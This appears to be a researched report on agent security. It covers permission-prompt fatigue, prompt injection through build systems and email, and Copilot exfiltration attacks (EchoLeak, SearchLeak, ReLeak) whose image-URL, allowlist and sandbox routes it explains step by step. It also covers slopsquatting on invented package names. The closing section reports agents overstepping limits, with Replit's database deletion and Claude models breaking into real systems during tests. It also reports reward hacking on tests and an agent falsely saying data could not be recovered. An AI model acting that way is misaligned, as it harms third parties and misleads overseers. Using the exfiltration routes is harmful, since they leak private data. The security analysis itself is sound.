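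Requiring agents to ask about everything may add little protection, because people approve nearly everything they are asked about. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so these figures don't prove that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

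Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic considers many of those rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

An experiment described in the same article gives better evidence about attention. Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the firm replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

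Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so it had a reason to want these results. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if real users did three times as well, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

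Gomes and McPeak of Cursor similarly write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading approval prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Cursor now gives new users an automated reviewer by default. The reviewer interrupts the user in about 7% of chats. When it blocks an action, it usually sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue.

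Manual approval is still the default in VS Code, although many read-only commands run without it. The editor can require confirmation before an agent edits a sensitive file, but Microsoft warns that the auto-approval modes can bypass this check. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox where prompt injection is a concern. A sandbox does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular command, but VS Code's covers only some of an agent's tools.

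Newer models may also be harder to mislead. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated reviewer. With all permission checks bypassed, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%, so most of the resistance probably came from the models themselves. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who can keep adapting to the current one would probably do better. The tests also used an agent browsing the web, so they don't directly measure the attacks Marzouk found.

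### Agents in build systems

Software teams use automated build systems, such as GitHub Actions, to test and publish their code. Some now use agents in these systems to sort bug reports, label proposed changes or reply to users. Anyone can usually file a report on a public project. Before agents, these reports were mainly text for maintainers to read, but an agent may treat the text as instructions, and the build system often holds credentials for changing the code or publishing a new version.

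The security company Aikido described this problem around the time of Marzouk's research and named it PromptPwnd. Its researcher Rein Daelman said that any project using AI for such tasks was at risk of leaking secrets or letting an attacker alter its code. That claim is too broad, because an agent that can only add labels to issues gives an attacker little to exploit. Marzouk saw the problem as another example of why "Secure for AI" is needed, this time in a build system rather than an editor.

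AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company found a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build configuration. An outsider had got their own code into a released version of the extension. The incident shows the danger of giving a build system broad credentials, but it isn't evidence about planted text, because no agent had read a malicious issue. The Next Web reports a weakness closer to Aikido's warning, in which attackers could have used prompt injection on GitHub to steal credentials from Claude Code.

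Nobody is present to approve an agent's actions in a build system, so the rules have to be set in advance. Recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in Manual mode by default and refuse any action that would need approval unless the developer has already allowed it. Some earlier versions could start these runs in auto mode. Microsoft now advises developers to limit the tools available to unattended cloud agents and, where appropriate, to let only people with permission to change the project trigger a run.

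The restriction on who can trigger a run stops a stranger from starting the agent by filing an issue, but it also rules out some of the most useful jobs, such as answering new users automatically. A maintainer may still ask the agent to look at a stranger's issue, and the agent will then read whatever the stranger wrote.

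## Script flaws and remote images in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a worker's email, chats and files. It works inside Microsoft's office programs and often displays its answers as part of a web page, which exposed it to cross-site scripting, in which a stranger's text runs as code, and to remote images, which a page loads from someone else's server. Both were old problems on the web, but in Copilot they could put a company's private email and documents at risk.

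### How cross-site scripting became serious

stack.watch's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) defines cross-site scripting as a failure to neutralise text that a user controls before putting it in a web page for other users. Suppose a forum lets people post comments, and someone posts a piece of code. A careful forum converts the code so that browsers display it as text. If the forum inserts it unchanged, the browser of everyone who reads the comment will run it, with the same rights as the forum's own code.

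Those rights gave an attacker little power on most early websites, which showed everyone the same pages. A stranger's script could deface a page or fill the screen with pop-ups. Once sites began to offer accounts and keep visitors signed in with login cookies, a script running in the page could use a visitor's session to read their messages or post in their name.

CERT/CC warned in February 2000 that such scripts could capture passwords. The most famous example appeared on the social network MySpace in October 2005, when Samy Kamkar put a script in his profile that made logged-in visitors add him as a friend and copied itself into their profiles. The "Samy worm" spread to more than a million accounts in about a day, and MySpace had to take the site offline to remove it. Kamkar stole nothing, but the worm showed how much a script could do when visitors were logged in.

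MITRE, which runs the CVE list, found that cross-site scripting rose from about 2% of new CVEs in 2001 to 16% in 2005, when it became the most common type. Over that period programmers were writing far more web applications and researchers had learned how easy these flaws were to find, so the rise doesn't measure the danger. Individual flaws still often get medium severity scores, because the victim usually has to visit the affected page and the script can normally reach only what that site holds.

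### The Excel flaw of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26144, a cross-site scripting flaw in Excel. Many desktop programs now use web technology to display parts of their windows, so they can have web flaws too. Excel also has Copilot's Agent mode, which carries out tasks in a workbook over several steps. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's advisory, in which Microsoft warns that an attacker could make Agent mode "exfiltrate data via unintended network egress", that is, send data out over a connection it was not supposed to make.

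Microsoft labelled the flaw Critical and gave it a high CVSS score of 7.5. It judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account or any action by the victim.

Microsoft published almost nothing about how the attack works. PC Perspective complained in *Leveraging Copilot In Excel To Steal Data Without Any User Interaction* (2026) that even the more detailed coverage didn't explain how an attacker could get Copilot to leak anything. TechRadar's *This 'fascinating' Microsoft Excel security flaw teams up spreadsheets and Copilot Agent* (2026) describes a mixture of cross-site scripting and prompt injection, which is plausible, but Microsoft's advisory doesn't mention planted instructions. The case is a clearer example of a company rating an old type of flaw by what an agent could do with it than of an old flaw getting a new rating, because Microsoft hasn't said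 how old the faulty code is.

### Where the lower score came from

STAR Labs' *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the same flaw with a medium severity score of 4.7 and notes that an attack requires user interaction. The NVD assigned that score separately, and Microsoft did not lower its own.

The NVD appears to have added its score between 11 and 13 March. cvefeed.io's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists only Microsoft's 7.5 in a version from 11 March, while GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a copy of the NVD record as it stood on 13 March, lists both scores. Microsoft updated its own entry on 19 June and kept the 7.5, according to GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

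STAR Labs seems to have combined the two assessments. Its page gives the NVD's base score of 4.7 but Microsoft's "high" rating for loss of confidentiality. It also gives Microsoft's temporal score of 6.5, which adjusts the base score for factors such as whether attack code exists. Under this version of CVSS, that adjustment can't raise a score, so the 6.5 can't have come from a base score of 4.7.

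The NVD disagreed with Microsoft on three scoring questions. It decided that the user must take some action, that the attacker would learn only a limited amount, and that the harm would spread beyond the flawed component. It gave no reasons, but analysts give much the same answers for cross-site scripting on an ordinary website, where someone opens a page and a script reads part of what the browser holds. The NVD's description of the flaw also doesn't mention Copilot, which appears only in the questions and answers of Microsoft's advisory.

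The most likely explanation is therefore that the NVD scored a typical script flaw, while Microsoft scored a script flaw with an agent attached. If so, the gap between 4.7 and 7.5 roughly indicates how much the agent added to the severity. It is only a rough indication because the two organisations may also have had different information about the flaw.

### The preview pane and the risk of attack

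Microsoft's advisory says the Excel flaw can't be exploited through the preview pane, which displays a file's contents without opening it. TechRadar reported that it could, but Microsoft is the better source because it had the details. The mistake may have come from two other Office flaws that Microsoft fixed on the same day. daily.dev's *Critical Microsoft Excel bug weaponizes Copilot Agent* (2026) notes that both could be triggered from the preview pane. It is unclear what triggers the Excel attack, since Microsoft says the victim doesn't have to do anything.

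Nobody is known to have used the flaw. Microsoft thought exploitation unlikely, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none on the day after the fix. On 29 October, the statistical model EPSS estimated a chance of about 1.3% that attackers would try to use the flaw in the next 30 days. Companies that could not install the update immediately could limit outgoing traffic from Office programs or turn off Copilot's agent, according to daily.dev. Either measure would have cut the script flaw's connection to the outside without fixing the flaw itself.

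PC Perspective quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, as calling this "an attack scenario we're likely to see more often". Later that year, researchers disclosed more attacks that combined Copilot with old web flaws, so his forecast was broadly right. But he gave no number or date, and similar attacks on Copilot had been public since 2025.

### How an image can carry data out

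A web page usually contains the addresses of its pictures rather than the pictures themselves, and the browser automatically requests each picture from the server at its address. The server's owner can record every address requested. An address can include extra text, so whoever writes the address can use that text to send the owner a message.

Advertisers and spammers have long put tiny remote images in emails to learn who opened them, and many email programs responded by not loading such images automatically. The sender learned little else, because they had to write the image's address before sending the email and so couldn't include anything from the recipient's other mail.

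A chat assistant can write a new image address after reading a user's email. Most assistants format their answers with Markdown, a set of text symbols that produce headings, links and images. Suppose an email contains planted instructions to find a confidential figure and include it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. If the assistant follows the instructions, the browser requests the image when it displays the answer, and the attacker's server logs the figure. The user may see a broken picture or nothing at all.

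A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it, so images are more dangerous than links even though they seem more harmless.

### The first reports, in 2023

In March 2023, soon after chat assistants became popular, Roman Samoilenko showed that text copied from a malicious web page and pasted into ChatGPT could make it leak the conversation through an image. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog *Embrace The Red*, then found the same weakness in several products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open and follow instructions hidden there.

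Rehberger reported the Bing Chat problem in April 2023, and Microsoft fixed it in June by limiting where the chat page could load images from. He also contacted OpenAI in April, but it did not begin checking image addresses in ChatGPT until December, and the check was incomplete at first.

Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, was the best early warning of what happened to Copilot. In autumn 2023 Google let Bard read users' Gmail and documents. Rehberger and two colleagues quickly showed that a shared document could make it leak a conversation through an image. Google already had a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load content from. The researchers got around it by sending the data through a Google service on the list that let anyone run small programs. Google fixed the problem within about a month.

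It was public knowledge before the end of 2023 that remote images could carry data out of a chat, and that a list of approved sites would not prevent this if one of those sites could pass the data on.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, made public in June 2025, applied this to an assistant with access to a company's internal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found several ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's documents and follow those instructions.

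The attack got past a filter meant to detect planted instructions and another meant to remove outside links. Copilot's page also had a content security policy, but it allowed requests to Microsoft Teams, the company's chat program. One Teams service would fetch outside addresses, so the image request went to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The attack on Bard had used a Google service in much the same way.

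Aim Labs called the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from an outsider led the model to use private data the outsider had no right to see. Ravia expected it to appear in other chatbots and agents that look up documents before answering. This was a reasonable expectation, because researchers had already found this kind of leak in "a dozen different products", as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary with the same title. He considered EchoLeak another case of what he calls the lethal trifecta, a combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

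Aim Labs had reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time of publication. SERVTEP's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* rates the flaw 9.3, or critical. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

Another way to leak data from Copilot appeared within months. Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) reported in October that the researcher Adam Logue had leaked recent emails through the diagrams Copilot could draw. The attack began when a user asked Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet that contained instructions hidden in white text, and it needed one click.

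### SearchLeak

The security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) on 15 June 2026. Taler explains that the attack combined three weaknesses, each of which would have achieved little without the others.

The attack started with a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own website. Many sites let a link fill in the search box, which is harmless when a search only returns results to the person who clicked. But Copilot treated the text as instructions, so a stranger could tell it to search the victim's mail and put what it found in an image address. Varonis had already found this weakness in the consumer version of Copilot and called the attack Reprompt. Taler was surprised that it also worked in the business version.

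Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in an answer into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, and requested the image before the safeguard ran. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes runs first.

The page's content security policy would still have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing. Bing has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, and Bing's servers fetch that picture to run the search. The victim's browser therefore contacted only Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

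SearchLeak relied on server-side fetching to get data out, and Taler classes this step as SSRF. In the Capital One attack, the bank's firewall gave an outsider access to something internal, whereas Bing fetched an ordinary public address, as its designers intended. Anyone reviewing Bing alone would have had little reason to object. Company data could leak through this feature because another Microsoft product allowed every image request sent to Bing.

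In the attack Taler describes in detail, Copilot leaked the subject line of an email. That can be enough to do harm, since some services put security codes in subject lines. Taler also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as at risk. Copilot could search these with the victim's permissions, but Taler lists them only as things an attacker might have reached, and Varonis sells data security products.

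Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, says that the company had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, Critical on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, which is medium. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the NVD scored it 7.5 on the basis that no user action was necessary. Microsoft's assessment is more convincing here, since the victim has to click a link. For the Excel flaw, the positions were reversed, with the NVD treating user action as necessary and Microsoft treating it as unnecessary.

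### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak published three more attacks. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as zero-click ways to take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a year after EchoLeak. The team now belongs to Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how each attack began with an email that the victim never had to open. The next time the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. The attacks were "zero-click" in that the victim did nothing with the email, but each still required the victim to use Copilot.

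The three attacks differed in how the data got out. In one, Copilot put the data in an image address, which Bing then fetched, much as in SearchLeak. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link that included the data, and one of Microsoft's background services followed the link when it processed the file. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the assistant write and run small programs. These run in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent the data directly to an outside server.

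Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, and customers did not have to install anything. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same dates, though it relies on a single news report.

The table compares these attacks with the earlier ones. A dash means no score was available when Cato published. At that time, two of the three ReLeak CVEs did not yet have full public records.

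| Attack | How the instructions arrived | How the data left | CVSS score from Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Image request through Teams | 9.3 | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Link that the victim clicked | Image request through Bing | 6.5 | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Program run by Copilot | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, documents | Email | Link in a saved file | – | 11 November 2026 |
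| ReLeak, images | Email | Image request through Bing | – | 15 November 2026 |

### Why closing one exit left others

Bing appears twice in the table. Microsoft said in June that it had fully fixed SearchLeak, but less than three months later Cato reported another leak through Bing. These statements can both be true, because SearchLeak needed all three of its weaknesses and repairing any one would have stopped it. Microsoft didn't say in its advisory which it repaired. If it only changed how Copilot handled links or when the safeguard ran, Bing would still have passed on data for anyone who found another way to get an image into an answer.

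Lists of approved sites have a more general weakness, which is that they approve sites by domain name, and a large company may offer hundreds of services under one name. Some of those services, such as link previews and image searches, will fetch a web address supplied by a stranger. Taler advises security teams to treat every approved site that does this as a possible way for data to leak out. Google could have applied this rule to Bard in 2023, and Microsoft could have used it to find the Teams and Bing routes before outsiders did.

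Even a perfect list of image sites would not have stopped the other two ReLeak attacks. The browser enforces the content security policy, but it was not involved when Microsoft's servers processed a saved file or ran a program, so each of those operations needed its own restriction. As Faisal notes, Copilot had gained the ability to write files and run code, and each of these abilities became another way for data to leak.

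All of these attacks use planted instructions, and Microsoft has not found a reliable way to stop Copilot from following them. Its filters failed against EchoLeak and, according to Cato, against all three ReLeak attacks. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, but five working ways to get data out of Copilot in eighteen months support that conclusion.

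Someone who knew the 2023 findings could have predicted that giving Copilot access to company mail would make remote images a serious problem, and that new abilities to contact the outside world would create more ways for data to leak. The failure of the code interpreter's sandbox was harder to predict, because Microsoft had designed the sandbox to have no network access and the flaw was in the implementation.

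A forecast of actual thefts would so far have been less accurate, because no real attacks using EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak are publicly known. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, since an unread email and an odd answer from Copilot leave little to investigate. Microsoft runs the service and can more easily check for attacks, so its statement that nobody exploited SearchLeak is some evidence that nobody did. For ReLeak, the public evidence is mainly that Cato knows of no affected customers, but Cato cannot see most customers.

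## Invented package names when agents install software

Language models sometimes recommend software that doesn't exist, and anyone can publish a program under the missing name. A coding agent can therefore install an attacker's program without reading any planted instructions, which attackers needed to make Copilot leak data.

### How a model comes to recommend a missing package

For common jobs, such as drawing a chart or reading a PDF, programmers install a package, which is a bundle of code that someone else has published. Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A one-line command with the package's name downloads it, and the package can run code on the computer as soon as it installs.

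Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) explains in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. An unclaimed name generally goes to whoever registers it first.

A language model without a search tool can't check the registry, so it writes a name that seems likely. Because package names follow familiar patterns, a wrong one can look normal. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* gives the example of react-codeshift, which a model apparently made by combining the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

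People make similar mistakes. In July 2025 Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, followed a project's documentation and tried to run a package that nobody had published. The registry returned a "not found" error. When a person installs software by hand, an invented name usually leads only to an error like this and a few minutes of looking for the right name. In 2021, when code-writing models were new, researchers considered whether the models might recommend malicious packages and rated the risk as low.

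If someone has registered the invented name, the install succeeds and that person's code runs with the user's permissions. A person might notice an unfamiliar name, although Eriksen admits in *npx Confusion* that he would have accepted the installer's request for confirmation without thinking. An agent with auto-approval can install the package without anyone seeing the name. If the install fails, the agent may try another name, so the user never learns that the model made a mistake.

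An attacker also has to know in advance which name to register. If a model keeps giving the same wrong name in answer to the same question, an attacker can ask it common programming questions and register the wrong names that recur. Registering any one name would achieve little if the model invented a different one every time.

### The first large study

Security researcher Bar Lanyado warned about invented package names in 2023. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, he recalls putting 457 questions to GPT-3.5 and getting at least one invented package for almost 30% of them. Registering such names became known as slopsquatting, a word Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

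Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues published the best-known measurements in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). They used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. The models invented 205,474 different names.

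*Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues' short account of their own study, reports that about 45% of invented package names came back every time the researchers repeated the question, and about 60% came back at least once in ten tries. Most names were specific to one model, however, so an attacker would often have needed to know which model the victims used.

These rates are out of date, since the team began work in February 2024, but they still circulate as if they were current. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) takes its headline from the study's overall average of 19.7%, which mostly reflects open models from 2023 and early 2024.

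The researchers looked for install commands in the models' answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which might help with the original question. A programmer wouldn't install every package a model named, so the rates don't mean that one install in five would have gone wrong.

### Newer models and agents that can look names up

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected almost 200,000 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models had hardly improved on this test in two years. The main change was that an open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

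The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from install commands and the lines of code that load packages, rather than asking the models for lists. Some of the five models were also their makers' smaller ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which he ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so stronger models might do better.

Such rates are also easy to get wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because he had counted some correct package names as inventions. A Python package can have a different name in code than in the registry, and he had mistaken some of the names used in code for invented ones. In November 2026 he checked every name against the live registries, and each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

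All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models at once, though the registries' rules block some of the names.

Small open models, which people often run on their own computers, still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 24.7% of the Python packages named by eight such models did not exist. Giving the models information from the package registry cut this to 11.5%.

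Churilov didn't test agents that can look names up, and good figures for them are scarce. The closest come from *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Cursor's command-line agent by asking it to download GitHub projects by name. The agent chose the right project 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first, but it skipped the search in 32% of runs and was wrong in 99.1% of those. The projects were mostly too new for the models to have learned about them, so an agent would probably do much better with well-known packages.

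Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker's package exists too. Even without an attacker, the wrong package can pass the check. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI. One of them, tabula, formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012, whereas a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDFs needs tabula-py.

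A useful check therefore has to consider what the package does and who published it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs a classifier on a package's metadata before it answers. This should catch some new and suspicious packages, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that attackers can write convincing documentation and set up a realistic project page.

### Tests with harmless packages

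Several researchers have registered invented package names to see who would install them. Lanyado noticed that models often recommended a package called huggingface-cli, a slightly wrong name for a real package. He published a harmless package under the wrong name in January 2024, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* on Simon Willison's Weblog.

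A download count doesn't show who downloaded the package or why. Eriksen found that a new npm package nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and sites that copy the registry, and then none. Lanyado's total is far higher, but some of those downloads may have come from people who guessed the name themselves because it was so close to the real one.

Eriksen's own test concerned react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written "skills", files of instructions for agents, to a public project on GitHub. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese. By the time Eriksen claimed the package name on 14 January 2026, the name appeared in 237 projects, none of them major.

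After the usual burst on the first day, the package got between one and four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but he had only download counts as evidence. How the name spread is more important. Once someone had saved it in a file, agents could keep trying to install the package even if no model invented the name again, so a better model would not remove the danger.

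Alon Hertz and other researchers produced stronger evidence in August 2026. Many companies now publish llms.txt files, which present a website's content in a form that agents can read easily. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, reports that the researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors, and that 120 of them had a file naming packages or web domains nobody had registered.

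The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when they ran. The server received a response from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the packages also recorded which programs had started each install, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

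This test shows that agents install unknown packages inside large companies. It is weaker evidence about invented names, because the agents took the names from the companies' own documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions both invented and outdated references, and an outdated one may be a mistake that a person made and nobody corrected.

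### Malicious use so far

Confirmed harm from invented names was small as of late 2026. The clearest evidence of malicious use comes from Churilov, who tracked 2,282 invented names for about six months and found that someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. He didn't inspect most of the others, so more may have carried malware, but some registrations probably came from researchers protecting the names.

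Churilov also found at least 23 names that models still suggested even though the registries had removed malware published under them. The packages once existed, so these names are not quite inventions. He considers them natural targets, but npm has put its own placeholders on 13 of them, which should stop anyone else from claiming those.

Some of the 23 names labelled as malware may have belonged to researchers' tests. Churilov identified them using OSV, a public database. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, researchers hunting for bug bounties accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV between October 2024 and January 2025.

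OpenSourceMalware describes a malicious package published under an invented name, which had 168,000 downloads and was still on npm after people had reported it. The download count doesn't show how many followed a model's suggestion, or whether anyone lost anything. Churchill reports the software firm Softjourn's account of a near miss, in which an engineer was about to install a malicious package that a coding agent had recommended. The engineer looked at the project's page first, as the firm's rules required, and saw that the project was only a few days old.

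Koi Security's *PhantomRaven* describes 126 malicious npm packages that stole programmers' credentials and were downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. The download count doesn't show how many victims got a package's name from a model.

### Fewer invented names or more unattended installs

Better models should invent fewer package names, but agents are installing more software without human review. If models invented names half as often per install while unreviewed installs tripled, attempts to install nonexistent packages would still rise by half.

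The leading models invented package names at about the same rate in 2026 as in 2024, but over that period many programmers moved from copying a model's suggestions to letting an agent act on them. Exposure has therefore probably grown, though attackers have made little visible use of it. They may not need to, since campaigns such as PhantomRaven can reach many programmers anyway. Agents that look up package names could reduce the exposure, but only if they do so nearly every time.

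The registries could show more directly which trend is stronger, because their logs record requests for packages that don't exist. Larson suggested the word "slopsquatting" while discussing these logs, which would reveal the missing names people were trying to install. If registries regularly published the number of such requests, with agents and people counted separately, the figures would show whether agents were making the mistake more often. The registries would have to withhold the names, because attackers could use them to choose what to register. They would also have to allow for typing errors and companies' private packages, which produce failed requests too.

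Researchers could also repeat Churilov's count of registered names every six months, using his figure of about 1% as a baseline, and inspect what the packages contain. A rise in the number of packages carrying malware would be more serious than a rise in failed requests, because requesting an invented name that nobody has registered only produces an error message.

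## Overreach by agents in tests and at work

Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds what its user asked for or allowed. Unlike an invented package name, which does little harm until someone else registers it, overreach can do harm with no attacker involved. People had already seen the behaviours behind it in chatbots and coding tests before many agents had access to live systems.

### Why overreach looked like a quality problem

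A model that lacks some detail may guess it instead of asking. If a tool refuses a request, the model may look for another way to get the same result. The best-known examples come from programming, where developers check code with automated tests. A model that can't get its program to pass may edit the test, or write a program that simply returns the answers the test expects. Anthropic described both in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. (A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks.)

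Training can encourage these habits. Developers have a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. If the check has a gap, the model can earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes across five models. For one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the most common argument was that the tests wouldn't check. In another episode, the model worked out that an answer was 7 but gave 6 because it expected the answer key to list 6.

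Overreach in a chat or a practice exercise produces a wrong answer or a bad program, which the user can reject. Counting this as poor quality assumed that someone would look at the work before it affected anything important. That made sense in these settings, especially since users also dislike a model that keeps stopping to ask questions.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent could still write to the app's live database, and it deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him he couldn't get the data back. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

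Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Masad also promised easier recovery from backups and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

These changes mostly limit what the agent can access. That is sensible, because Lemkin had only told the agent about the freeze, and nothing in the software enforced it. The same disobedience on a practice copy of the database would have been an annoyance. The agent's false statement about recovery is harder to prevent with permissions, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

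### Four break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases among 141,006 test runs in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In August it found a fourth in records it had missed in its first search.

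All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had left off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, as is standard in these tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

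In the earliest case, from January 2026, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. The abort command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it got into an unrelated party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of its computing budget.

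In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag where it was supposed to be and then attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. Across these runs, it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. In July, Anthropic considered this case the most serious of the three in its effect on the victim.

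Claude Mythos 5 used the same method as the attackers in the previous section. It read a document saying that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed an unregistered Python package, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. This took most of the session, and at one point the model tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter that company's live database.

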